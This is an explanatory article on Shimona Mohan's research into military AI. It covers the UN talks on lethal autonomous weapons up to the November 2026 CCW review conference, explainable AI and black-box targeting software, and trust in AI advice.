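# Shimona Mohan on military AI, autonomous weapons and gender bias

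## Who Shimona Mohan is, and the debate she joined (to 2021)

Shimona Mohan is an Indian researcher on military AI, meaning any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, from logistics and decision support to weapons. She works in Geneva at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). Before that she worked in New Delhi at the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a public policy think tank, where she wrote briefs and commentaries on autonomous weapons, AI systems that nobody can fully explain, and gender bias in military technology.

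Mohan studied political science at Miranda House, a college of the University of Delhi, then took a master's degree in international affairs at the Geneva Graduate Institute. In August 2021 she and three co-authors published a study of autonomous weapons and existing law, based on selected national regulations and interviews with experts. Before joining ORF, she also held an early-career post at UNIDIR, where she returned after ORF. She was a Graduate Professional working on gender, disarmament and new technologies. Youth4Disarmament's *Shimona Mohan*, a biography from late 2022, lists the post as a past one, and two publications suggest she held it in or around 2021. Chandler (2021) thanked Mohan for her comments in *Does Military AI Have Gender?*, a UNIDIR report, and in December 2021 UNIDIR published a paper on gender and arms control in South and South East Asia that Mohan wrote with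 Renata Dalaqua and Hana Salama.

ORF was publishing Mohan's work by August 2022. A year later she turned to gender and military AI in *Filling the Blanks* (Mohan, 2023), which she signed as a Research Assistant at ORF's Centre for Security, Strategy and Technology. An undated Outlook interview from about the same time, *Hypersexualising Women, Men Depicted As Warriors*, introduced her as a Junior Fellow there. UNIDIR listed her as an Associate Researcher on 23 January 2024, a few weeks before it launched its Women in AI Fellowship. She most likely returned to the institute between August 2023 and that January. Her current UNIDIR staff profile, *Shimona Mohan*, lists her as a Researcher in the Integrated Approaches and Security and Technology programmes. In the latter she belongs to the Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, which UNIDIR (2026) describes as its permanent global platform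 for AI governance in that field.

She writes about policy in briefs, papers, book chapters, factsheets and op-eds, and discusses it in podcasts and interviews. She has presented her research to the UN General Assembly and to the diplomats who negotiate on autonomous weapons, and she has led training on AI and cybersecurity for officials from more than 75 countries. She seldom reports new data. *Filling the Blanks* has 50 endnotes and no measurements of its own, so its factual claims are only as reliable as the studies and news reports it cites.

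Mohan's two employers, the Observer Research Foundation (ORF) and UNIDIR, both publish disclaimers assigning views to the author, so on paper their writers have much the same freedom. In practice, a think-tank writer can name the states that obstruct a negotiation and advise the others to leave. Mohan did roughly that in a January 2023 ORF commentary, arguing that the weapons talks should move to a forum less hampered by the need for consensus. UNIDIR is an autonomous institution inside the UN. Its director reports to the General Assembly every year, as UNIDIR's *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* shows, and it depends on voluntary contributions, some of them from governments. Its researchers brief the same delegations whose conduct they might want to criticise. They do still take positions, as Chandler did in recommending bans on some military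 AI. But if Mohan's UNIDIR texts seem more reserved than her ORF ones, that is probably not evidence that she has changed her mind.

### Weapons without an agreed definition

The debate Mohan joined as a student concerns lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). As a working description, these are weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. States have not agreed on a definition, and the terms "lethal" and "autonomous" are both problematic.

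"Lethal" is the easier word. In *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin prefers to drop it. He points out that whether a weapon kills depends on how someone uses it, and that an autonomous weapon can damage property or injure people without killing anyone.

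"Autonomous" is harder to define because autonomy comes in degrees. For decades, warships have carried guns that detect an incoming missile and shoot it down without waiting for an operator. A definition that included those guns would open existing arsenals to negotiation, while one that excluded any weapon over which a human keeps some influence might cover nothing that an army owns or plans to buy. The definition therefore determines which states have to give something up, and states that build such weapons have reason to want a narrower one than states that fear them.

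In a 2023 commentary for the Observer Research Foundation, Mohan gives another cause of the stalemate. She writes that most delegates are diplomats with only a general idea of the technology, so they repeat the same arguments about autonomy and "meaningful human control" (the idea that a person must keep real authority over the use of force) without anyone to clear up the technical points. This can explain only part of the stalemate. She also reports that the United States defends the talks for their mix of diplomatic, military, legal and technical expertise, and the governments with the most engineers have not agreed with one another any sooner than the rest.

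### From a human rights report to arms-control talks

Autonomous weapons reached the UN as a human rights issue. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented a report on "lethal autonomous robots" to the Human Rights Council and urged states to halt their development until they had agreed on a legal framework. That November the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decided to take up the issue, and they held informal expert meetings from 2014. This is why accounts differ on when the debate started. Boulanin counts from 2013, while Mohan says the dialogue began a couple of years after the Heyns report.

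The CCW is a 1981 treaty against weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. It has 128 states parties (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). It consists of a short general text and separate protocols on particular weapons, including landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. States that want binding rules on autonomous weapons could add another protocol. The change of forum altered the question, because human rights law starts from the right to life and applies to police forces as much as to armies, while the CCW deals with armed conflict and its parties weigh humanitarian concerns against military necessity. The Human Rights Council can also pass resolutions by majority vote, whereas the CCW's parties do not.

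Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has carried on the work. India held the first chair, an appointment that an article for the Observer Research Foundation called a new page in arms-control diplomacy in December 2016. Despite its name, the group consists of government delegations, which any party to the CCW may send. International organisations and campaigners attend as observers. The delegations meet in Geneva for about a week at a time. The chair circulates a draft, delegations propose changes, and at the end of the session they try to adopt a report with conclusions and recommendations. The report is not binding. It goes to the annual meeting of the treaty's parties, or every five years to a review conference, where the parties decide whether to renew the group's mandate or start negotiating a protocol.

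Every one of these steps requires consensus, which in UN practice means that no delegation formally objects. There is no vote, silence counts as assent, and a majority of any size cannot overrule a single state. There is a serious argument for the rule, since a weapons treaty does little good if the states that make the weapons stay outside it, and a veto gives them a reason to keep taking part. But the rule also lets a single delegation strike out a phrase or block a whole report. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia used this power as recently as November 2026 to keep the word "negotiate" out of a review conference's final report.

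The group's main achievement before 2021 was a list of 11 Guiding Principles, adopted in 2019. Under these principles, the law of armed conflict applies fully to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. States should keep these weapons within a responsible chain of command, check that new ones are legal, assess their risks, and guard them against hacking and theft by terrorists. Delegates also agreed not to describe the weapons in human terms and not to hold back civilian technology, and they affirmed that the CCW is a suitable forum for discussing autonomous weapons.

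None of the principles defines LAWS, prohibits any weapon or specifies how much control a person must keep. Mohan regards them as a lowest common denominator, which seems right as a description of their ambition. They were still of some use. Boulanin found that the written proposals states submitted in 2022 converged on compliance with the law and on human responsibility, which the principles had largely covered, and that states were now willing to spell out what those two points would mean for a weapon's design and use.

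In 2021 the group failed to adopt a substantive report. According to Boulanin, Russia, with India and Cuba in particular, opposed most of the draft, and the Belgian chair, Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, could only reissue it as a summary under his own responsibility. India had chaired the group four years earlier. Many delegations had hoped for a new political commitment from the review conference that December, but they got little more than the old mandate with minor adjustments. Sixteen states signed a statement condemning abuse of the consensus practice, without naming Russia.

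### What the law of armed conflict requires

The procedural fights reflected a disagreement about whether existing law is enough. No party denies that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, governs these weapons. The International Court of Justice found in its advisory opinion on nuclear weapons that this law covers future weapons as well as past ones, as *The Need to Strengthen International Humanitarian Law* (Cleveland Experts Meetings, 2025) notes. How the law applies is less settled, and *Regional Perspectives on the Application of International Humanitarian Law* (UNIDIR, 2025) still found much uncertainty after a decade of talks.

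Three rules matter most, and one example illustrates all three. Suppose an army sends a drone over a road behind enemy lines to find and destroy ammunition trucks. The drone carries a camera and image-recognition software, and it can circle for two hours. Nobody gives it further instructions after launch.

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects. From the air, perhaps in dust or at dusk, the software has to tell a truck full of shells, which is a lawful target, from a farmer's truck of the same make. Proportionality prohibits attacking even a lawful target if the attacker should expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage. If the ammunition truck pulls up beside a crowded bus, someone has to weigh destroying the shells against harming the passengers, and there is no set formula for that. Precaution is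 the duty to take every feasible step to spare civilians, including verifying the target, choosing the time and weapon with care, and calling off the strike when circumstances change. Here it might mean waiting three minutes until the bus has gone.

In an ordinary airstrike, a pilot or an operator can look at the road just before firing. The commander in this example made all the judgements up to two hours earlier, based on how the road might look later. Some states hold that a commander can satisfy the law by limiting where and for how long the weapon operates and what type of target it can attack. Others want a human to supervise the weapon throughout, and the International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

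Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state, when it develops or acquires a new weapon, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. In practice, military lawyers examine the design, intended use and test results, and may approve the weapon, reject it or attach conditions. For a drone that identifies military trucks, they would want to know how often it mistakes a civilian truck for a military one, and in what weather.

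Each state reviews its own weapons. Mohan objects that armed forces and allied research agencies have sole power over these reviews, that outsiders do not know their methods, and that governments have not even agreed to share good practice voluntarily. She adds that only a few countries are known to conduct reviews. She also writes that international law requires all countries to review new weapons, but Article 36 binds only the parties to the Protocol, which do not include India or the United States. Lawyers dispute whether customary law imposes the same duty on other states, although a state that must not use illegal weapons has an obvious reason to check.

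### Training data and the black box

A reviewer can take a conventional shell apart and work out what it will do. Software that recognises trucks is different because nobody writes down the rule it follows. Developers collect many thousands of images, and human annotators give each one a label such as "military truck" or "civilian truck". The model starts as a large set of adjustable numbers. It guesses a label for each image, and a training program compares the guess with the annotator's label and shifts the numbers slightly to bring the next guess closer. After many repetitions the model classifies most of the examples correctly, and its developers test it on new images. Engineers call such a system a black box because its developers can read every one of its millions of numbers and still be unable to tell which feature of a picture, such as the shape of the cargo bed or the mud on the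 road, led to the answer "military truck".

In supervised learning, a model learns from labelled examples. The labels are the supervision, though the name is easily misunderstood. In her interview with Outlook, Mohan describes it as a method in which a developer oversees the data and the processing and can correct the system when something goes wrong, whereas an unsupervised system learns by itself and shows its errors only in its output. But a supervised model can be just as opaque as an unsupervised one, and its developers also often discover a fault only when it gives a wrong answer. Mohan gives a better account in *Filling the Blanks*, where she links supervision to the labels and treats the black box as a problem of supervised systems as well.

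The choice of training examples matters as much as their labels. Chandler mentions that Google's translation system improved when its developers used the carefully translated bilingual records of the Canadian Parliament. Armies have no equivalent for combat, where conditions vary more than any sample can and the enemy tries to deceive the camera. A lawyer reviewing the drone may learn that it classified 97 of 100 test images correctly. But if all the military trucks in the training set stood on muddy tracks, the model may have learned to recognise mud, and a test on similar pictures would not reveal this.

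## Explainable AI, data and trust in military systems (2022)

Explainable AI (XAI) methods are meant to help people understand why an AI system gave a given output. In *Managing Expectations*, Mohan (2022) asked whether these methods could solve the black-box problem for armed forces. She concluded that XAI would help less than its supporters expected, and only if armed forces also trained their people and accepted outside oversight.

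The Observer Research Foundation published the brief in August 2022. Mohan calls it a scoping exercise. She read policy documents, technical papers and news reports, and interviewed experts that June. Seven of the 49 endnotes cite interviews with unnamed experts at four organisations: the Center for a New American Security, the Responsible AI Institute, the AI Asia Pacific Institute and the University of Pretoria. None is a government or an armed force. She cites only these interviews for two of her main points, that one explanation can hide another and that military XAI needs independent oversight.

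### Flawed data and the horse pictures

Mohan warns armed forces of two problems with AI. Training data may be flawed, and the model then picks up the flaws, including the gender bias she wrote about the following year. The algorithm may also process good data in a way that its users can neither detect nor explain. Users often notice either fault only in the output, and by then a unit may have lost people, equipment or information.

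Mohan illustrates this with the "Clever Hans" effect, named after a horse that could supposedly count but was responding to cues from the people around him. She describes an image classifier that recognised horses by the watermarks and copyright tags on their pictures. The example comes from an experiment, for which she cites a newspaper article.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a neural network with an older kind of model on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both classifiers scored very well on the usual tests. The researchers then made heatmaps of the parts of a picture that contributed most to each model's answer. The neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried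 a source tag. Cutting out the tag sharply lowered the older model's "horse" score, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed that model's answer from "car" to "horse". According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers of the competition that used these pictures had overlooked the tags for years.

Mohan uses the horse example to show the danger of black boxes, and it does show that a model can score well on tests while using a bad rule. But it is also a success for explainable AI, because an explanation method exposed the fault. The neural network had a different fault, which was that it partly recognised aeroplanes by the plain blue padding at the edges of their pictures. The researchers missed this when they looked through the heatmaps by eye, and found it only after a program had sorted the heatmaps into groups.

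### DARPA's programme and the two kinds of method

Much of the work on XAI began with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense. Gunning presented the programme to prospective contractors in August 2016, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, and the research ran from 2017 to 2021, according to Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* says the programme aimed to produce more explainable models that still predicted accurately, and to enable users to understand, "appropriately trust" and manage them. The teams worked on two kinds of problem: picking out events of interest in mixed media, as an intelligence analyst does, and steering an autonomous system through simulated missions.

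Mohan sorts the resulting methods into ante-hoc and post-hoc. An ante-hoc method uses a model simple enough for people to follow from the start. Rudin (2018) gives a real example in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, a model that predicts whether police will arrest someone again within two years. It predicts an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. An algorithm found these rules in data from Florida, but anyone can apply them by hand and see that the first applies only to men.

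A post-hoc method adds an explanation afterwards without changing the black box. Suppose the software on a drone that searches for ammunition trucks gives a picture a score of 0.90 for "military truck". When an analyst covers the cargo bed with a grey patch and runs the picture again, the score falls to 0.85. Covering the mud under the wheels instead lowers it to 0.30. The software was relying mostly on the mud, so the developers need better training pictures. Mohan calls this kind of method model-agnostic because it works on any model without access to its internal workings. Model-specific methods need that access. The one behind the horse heatmaps passes the final score back through the model step by step, dividing it among the pixels so that their shares add up to the score.

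### Mohan's case for modest expectations

Mohan's main objection is that the best-performing models are the hardest to explain, while simple, self-explanatory models perform less well. She sees no date by which research will remove this trade-off, and she wonders whether politicians will keep funding explainability if it reduces performance. She adds that a higher-performing system does not necessarily make more accurate or less biased decisions. This is confusing because performance normally means accuracy in this debate. If the black box is no more accurate, an army loses nothing by choosing the simple model. The remark makes sense if she means performance on a test, since the horse classifier did well on its test.

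Her second objection, based on a DARPA finding, is that the mental effort of interpreting an explanation can make people perform worse. The finding comes from user studies with some 12,700 participants, which Turek summarises in *Explainable AI (XAI)*. About 10,800 of them took part without supervision, for instance through an online marketplace for small jobs, so the results may not apply in a command post under fire. Mohan leaves out two other results that are relevant to weapons. Explanations improved performance only on tasks hard enough for people to need help, and they helped more when the AI was wrong.

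She also reports some experts' view that every explanation overshadows another. A classifier may have labelled a picture a horse because of the tail, the hooves or the background, and current methods cannot determine which of these matters to the user. Rudin shows two heatmaps for one picture of a dog, the first marking the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the second the evidence for "transverse flute". They look essentially the same, so someone who saw only the first would think the classification was well founded.

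Mohan therefore wants developers to begin by asking which users need to know what, and in what form. She recommends "explainability by design", a method by Huynh and colleagues in which developers list the explanations people will need, build the system to produce them, and have users assess the results. A mechanic, a targeting officer and a military lawyer would get different explanations of the same drone. She also wants armies to train the people who will read these explanations, and wants principles on how far users should rely on them.

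Her last proposal is standards and certificates. Civilian models exist, including a certificate that the Responsible AI Institute released in a trial version in 2022. Mohan calls the process behind it robust, but her source for that is an expert at the same institute. She does recognise more generally that companies and military contractors that write their own standards have an interest in easy ones, so she asks for independent oversight that does not treat explainability as "another tick-box". She does not say who would carry it out, or why states that refuse common legal reviews of their weapons would accept it.

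Four military cases show that work on explainable AI was at an early stage. In 2020 the Swedish Defence Research Agency began research meant to help soldiers form a mental picture of how an AI system works, help specialists learn from its tactics, help developers find faults before deployment, and improve compliance with the laws of war. The same year INS Valsura, an Indian Navy training base, called for papers on explainable AI at sea. The navy reasoned that senior officers would not adopt systems whose advice they did not trust. In 2022 the US Department of Defense invited proposals for explainable decision aids in wargames, and the UK Ministry of Defence made "understanding" one of its ethical principles for AI. Mohan acknowledges that nobody had yet published any measure of progress. In India the idea also had support outside the navy. Singh (2023), writing for an air-power think tank,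 wanted AI systems tested for traceability and explainability before they reached combat units.

### How general the trade-off is

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it a myth that more accurate models must be less interpretable. To illustrate this belief, she reproduces a chart from DARPA's call for proposals that plots learning performance against explainability. The chart was not based on data, and its axes had no units. Turek's slides label a later version "notional".

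Her evidence comes mostly from tables of meaningful facts, such as age or number of past offences. On the Florida data, the three-rule model was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool in use in American courts that takes in more than 130 factors. When she helped predict failures in New York City's power grid, the competing algorithms differed by at most one per cent. The team gained more from models it could read, because reading them revealed errors in the data.

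Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why this happens. For many data sets, many different models predict almost equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. This is most common when chance affects the outcome. For example, two people with identical records may not both be arrested again, and a more complex model can't predict which one will be. A photograph of a chair, by contrast, always shows a chair, so complexity can improve predictions more, and Rudin accepts that neural networks dominate vision and language.

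Mohan's trade-off therefore probably holds for the drone that looks for trucks, but probably not for much of an army's office work, such as predicting which engines will fail or which spare parts will run out. Even for vision models like the drone's, Rudin thinks developers can build in some interpretability. Mohan's brief covers both kinds of system without separating them.

Recent results suggest that interpretable models often perform only slightly worse than black boxes, if at all. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box scored 0.917 and an interpretable model 0.900 on a measure of how reliably a model ranks a positive case above a negative one. The researchers lean towards keeping the black box and explaining it, since simple predictors built from the explanations performed nearly as well. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and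 Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 pharmaceutical tasks, where interpretable models also lost only a limited amount of performance. *XNNTab* (2025) presents an interpretable neural network for tabular data that matched the black boxes on two data sets and fell slightly behind the best of them on another. None of these tests involved a weapon, and *Improving Explanations* (2026) describes the general question as still "contentious in the literature".

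From a legal perspective, the trade-off between accuracy and explainability can harm people either way. A less accurate weapon makes more errors, while a less explainable one makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for them, because a commander can say that the error was unforeseeable. The Asser Institute's *Performance or explainability* (2024) summarises work by Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers, who use existing rules, such as the duty to minimise risk to civilians, to decide how to balance the two.

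### Explaining a weapon that passes its tests

Wood (2024) argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that an army may not need to know why a weapon behaves as it does if it has tested the weapon thoroughly and knows how it will behave. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI. For example, an anti-radiation missile homes in on radar signals, and a ship's close-in gun reacts mainly to the speed and heading of whatever approaches. Crews need to predict what these weapons will do, and training is enough for that. When a weapon does contain AI, the AI is usually simple enough to understand.

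If a truly opaque weapon operates with no human watching, nobody can read its explanations. Explanations given before launch would have to cover every angle, lighting condition and temperature it might encounter, which would make them either too long to use or too short to be reliable. If a human is watching, they may have only seconds to decide, and a poor explanation can mislead them, as the husky and flute examples show. Wood fears that good explanations may also lead commanders to conclude that anyone can operate the system after some general training. Explainability would then become a "check box", a worry close to Mohan's own two years earlier.

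Wood offers the dog handler as an alternative. Handlers cannot see into a dog's mind, but long training with the dog teaches them when it will misbehave. Wood can tell apart six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, and doubts that a written description of them would help a stranger. He also cites the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing 290 people. In his view, the crew's overconfidence and a poor interface caused the disaster, and a more transparent system would not have prevented it. He would reserve explainable AI for designers and troubleshooters, although DARPA had built its programme around end users. A survey cited in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) similarly found that organisations often used explanations only internally, for troubleshooting.

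One weakness of the analogy is that a software update can alter a weapon's behaviour overnight, unlike a dog's, and leave its handler with out-of-date instincts. Wood also assumes that states act in good faith, test thoroughly and set their systems to hold fire in uncertain cases.

The best reply is *Targeting in the Black Box* (Lieber Institute, 2024) by Scott Sullivan, a professor at West Point, although he does not mention Wood. He argues that the law of armed conflict requires commanders to make judgements, and that a judgement needs reasons. A commander must make an honest determination from the available facts before attacking a civilian who has joined the fighting. They must also know what the military advantage is to weigh it against civilian harm, and what made something a target to verify it. Sullivan cites Israeli officials who credited the Habsora system with raising the number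 of potential targets in Gaza from 50 a year to more than 100 a day. One officer checking them around the clock would have about fourteen minutes for each.

Sullivan seems right about systems that recommend people or buildings for attack, but the commander there mostly needs evidence. An intercepted call or a video can justify a strike even if nobody can trace how the software found it, while even a perfect account of the software can't make up for bad evidence. Wood is right that explanations in flight are useless for the drone that nobody supervises. The legal review before deployment therefore matters more, and testing alone is not enough for that review. The horse classifier had passed its tests, and its developers could have tested for the tags only if they had already suspected them. Explanations can show a reviewer which cues a weapon responds to while it is still in a simulator, as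 Salmanowitz expected early on, in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018).

### Soldiers' trust in AI advice

Explainable AI methods have improved faster than the evidence that they help anyone. The title of *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) gives its main finding. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) states that developers still have no detailed definition of explainability that carries over from one autonomous system to the next, and recommends working out the requirements with each group of users. Mohan made much the same recommendation in 2022.

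The Indian Navy worried about too little trust, and some writers still do. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) points out that an advanced targeting assistant is useless if its operators distrust it and ignore its advice. Pfaff (2026), of the US Army War College, worries more about too much trust. In *From Reliability to Fit*, he argues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people tend to accept the output of a system that is usually right, even when they know that it sometimes fails. He thinks a good track record is a fair basis for trusting software that identifies vehicles, because someone can check the answers. He considers it a poor basis for trusting a plan or a forecast of what the enemy intends, because a plan that failed may still have been the best one available, and one that succeeded may have rested on a false pattern.

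Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, adds that trust depends on the task. A drone that reliably finds and destroys vehicles may not account for the civilians beside them. An infantry unit fighting another army might be right to trust it, while a peacekeeping force might be right not to. Pfaff and Wood draw on other people's experiments and did not test soldiers. If they are right, the training Mohan recommends should include practice with systems that are wrong. Explanations also helped DARPA's volunteers most when the system was wrong.

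## The weapons talks, responsible-use pledges and India, 2023 to 2026

In January 2023, Mohan wrote about the stalled weapons talks in "Catch (20)22", a commentary for the Observer Research Foundation. The catch is that the GGE is the only international body devoted to LAWS, so governments would make no progress without it, yet its annual meetings hold progress back. Governments that want no rules can insist that the GGE is the right place to discuss them, then block agreement there. Meanwhile, armies keep acquiring the weapons, and the chance to regulate them in advance disappears.

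Mohan blames the consensus rule first, and then the delegates' lack of technical knowledge. She names Russia, South Korea, Israel and Türkiye among the states that develop, test, use or sell autonomous weapons and may gain from having no rules. States that cannot build these weapons, or that fear an enemy's, may want rules soon. Because decisions need consensus, states that want no rules only have to wait, which Mohan calls a "tyranny of equals".

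Mohan proposes moving the talks out of the CCW, as governments did with landmines and cluster munitions. She suggests a civil-society initiative, a General Assembly conference like the one that produced the nuclear ban treaty, or a process led by a single state. She does not choose among these options or name a state that might lead.

### What the landmine and cluster-munition treaties achieved

Two earlier treaties support her point about speed. In October 1996, after the CCW had agreed only to restrict landmines, Canada invited governments to negotiate a ban, and they signed one 14 months later. Norway's process on cluster munitions took about 15 months from its first conference to an agreed text.

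The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions support Mohan's argument less on reach, because the United States, Russia, China and India joined neither. Russia has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine, and the United States began supplying Ukraine with cluster munitions in 2023. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, worried about Russia, gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty. Still, members of that treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and legal trade in mines has almost ended. A treaty on autonomous weapons could similarly shrink the market, because many of the states that want one would buy such weapons rather than make them.

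A mine is also easier to ban than a way of choosing targets. An inspector can count mines in a warehouse, but two drones that look identical may run different software, which an army can change in an afternoon. Negotiators would face this problem in any forum, so it justifies modest expectations but not staying in the CCW.

A treaty without the main military powers would leave out most of the weapons that matter, as the usual reply to Mohan points out. But the CCW offers less protection against this than its defenders imply, because its protocols are optional and each binds only the states that accept it. Russia could let others adopt a protocol on autonomous weapons and then decline to join. The CCW does give the military powers a say in the wording, which makes them more likely to accept the resulting protocol, but also makes the protocol more likely to require little of them.

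### The General Assembly and the rolling text

The General Assembly decides by vote, which made it the obvious alternative to the talks in Geneva. In December 2023 it adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against. The resolution commissioned a report on governments' views. A second resolution passed in 2024 by 166 votes to 3 and led to informal consultations in New York in May 2025. In late 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a third by 156 votes to 5, and this time the United States joined Russia in voting against. None of the three opened treaty negotiations, and their sponsors left the drafting to Geneva.

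In the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the GGE's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told the New York meeting that the group had a three-year mandate for the first time. Its task was to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether that instrument would be binding. In den Bosch wrote a draft, called the rolling text, and revised it as delegations commented.

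Support for turning the draft into a treaty grew quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). WILPF, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, counted more than 70 by the end of the first session of 2026, after a group of African states joined. By August, 66 of the supporting states were CCW parties, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. That was just over half of the CCW's membership, but a single objection there can block a decision.

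The group finished its report in the first week of September 2026. On the last evening, In den Bosch proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline. The report therefore bears Friday's date, although delegates adopted it early on Saturday.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

For the first time the GGE had a common description of LAWS, and it depends on a weapon's capability. In den Bosch told delegates that a weapon's purpose and main function are irrelevant, according to a machine-generated United Nations transcript of that last day. He also said that "specific group of targets" covers targets chosen by the people planning or carrying out an attack. A drone that can attack only one particular column of trucks chosen by officers therefore appears to fall outside the description, while a drone that can search a road and select any military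 trucks as targets falls inside it, even if its makers built it mainly for reconnaissance.

Delegations also agreed that control and human judgement are necessary to comply with the law of armed conflict, and that people must be able to understand a weapon's expected effects in different circumstances. They adopted measures on responsibility and on reducing risk over a weapon's life. In den Bosch credited 30 days of formal meetings, in which the rolling text moved delegates from political positions to legal, military and technical detail. Much the same kind of group made progress on definitions and human control once it had a text and enough time. This counts against part of "Catch (20)22", in which Mohan wrote that debate on both had stopped developing because diplomats lacked expert help.

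The veto still affected which provisions stayed in the text. At a preparatory meeting the next week, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. France said the missing points included legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission settings, and technical standards for testing. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of that meeting, also records the United States agreeing that the question of when to review modified weapons needed more time.

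Türkiye accepted the report only with a long list of understandings. It takes "must" in the text to mean obligations that a state already has. It is not a party to the First Additional Protocol, so it does not accept the passage on legal reviews as a new duty. It does not read "control" as constant human supervision, or anything in the report as an obligation to share source code or training data. It added that the group's work should not become a step towards a treaty. These reservations show how little the consensus settled, since a state could endorse every paragraph and still review its weapons as it liked, in secret. Mohan had already made this complaint about weapons reviews.

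### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The report went to the CCW's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. That day, The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) carried a Reuters report predicting difficult talks. *Reuters* (2026), a summary of the same reporting in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, lists the United States, Russia and Israel as powers that consider existing humanitarian law sufficient. The United States wanted five more years of work towards a non-binding agreement.

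Most states wanted a treaty. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in favour, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The main proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes how it was weakened. By Thursday evening, all of its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed words. On Friday afternoon, delegates considered a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. During the night, this became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. Under the draft at about two in the morning, states would still negotiate an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and by half past three both had been removed.

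States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Julien Thoni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, told reporters that the work should take two years. According to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), he expects it to separate weapons that the law already forbids from those that states can regulate. Løvold considers the result a failure because Russia or the United States can still veto any binding rule. Both descriptions are fair, since states will now write an instrument rather than just its elements but have not committed themselves to making it binding.

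Løvold treats Russia and the United States as partners in blocking the treaty. But diplomats quoted by the Guardian accused Russia of deliberate filibustering and thought the Americans were looking for a compromise, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The difference matters to a treaty's supporters because a state has no reason to bargain unless it wants some agreement, even a weak one.

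Events in November matched what Mohan wrote about consensus almost exactly, but that does not mean the majority will leave the talks. In September, South Africa had asked for a clear mandate to negotiate, but in the same statement it warned against taking the matter to another forum, because separate processes could deepen divisions. Sri Lanka, also in favour of a treaty, wanted more flexible use of the consensus rule, according to a United Nations transcript of the meeting's first day. Panama came closer to Mohan's view and doubted whether a group that repeated ten years of discussion was worth its cost. A breakaway process needs a government willing to host and pay for it, and many others willing to offend Washington and Moscow. That is much harder than committing to the aim of a treaty, as the 98 states had done.

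### Mohan's emphasis in 2025

Between those two moments, Mohan discussed the subject with Charukeshi Bhatt of Carnegie India in an August 2025 podcast, *Military AI and Autonomous Weapons* (Bhatt and Mohan, 2025). According to Carnegie's episode notes, which paraphrase her, the dangers of military AI fall into inherent and applied risks. Inherent risks include design faults, biased data, attacks that deceive the software, and users who trust it too much or too little. Applied risks come from what people do with the system. They may misuse it in targeting, misread a situation and escalate a conflict, or combine it with nuclear or cyber weapons.

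The division helps decide who should act, since engineers can fix a fault in a model but only governments can agree on how to avoid escalation. However, the risk that a soldier trusts a system too much belongs in both groups, because it depends on training and time pressure as well as on the system's design.

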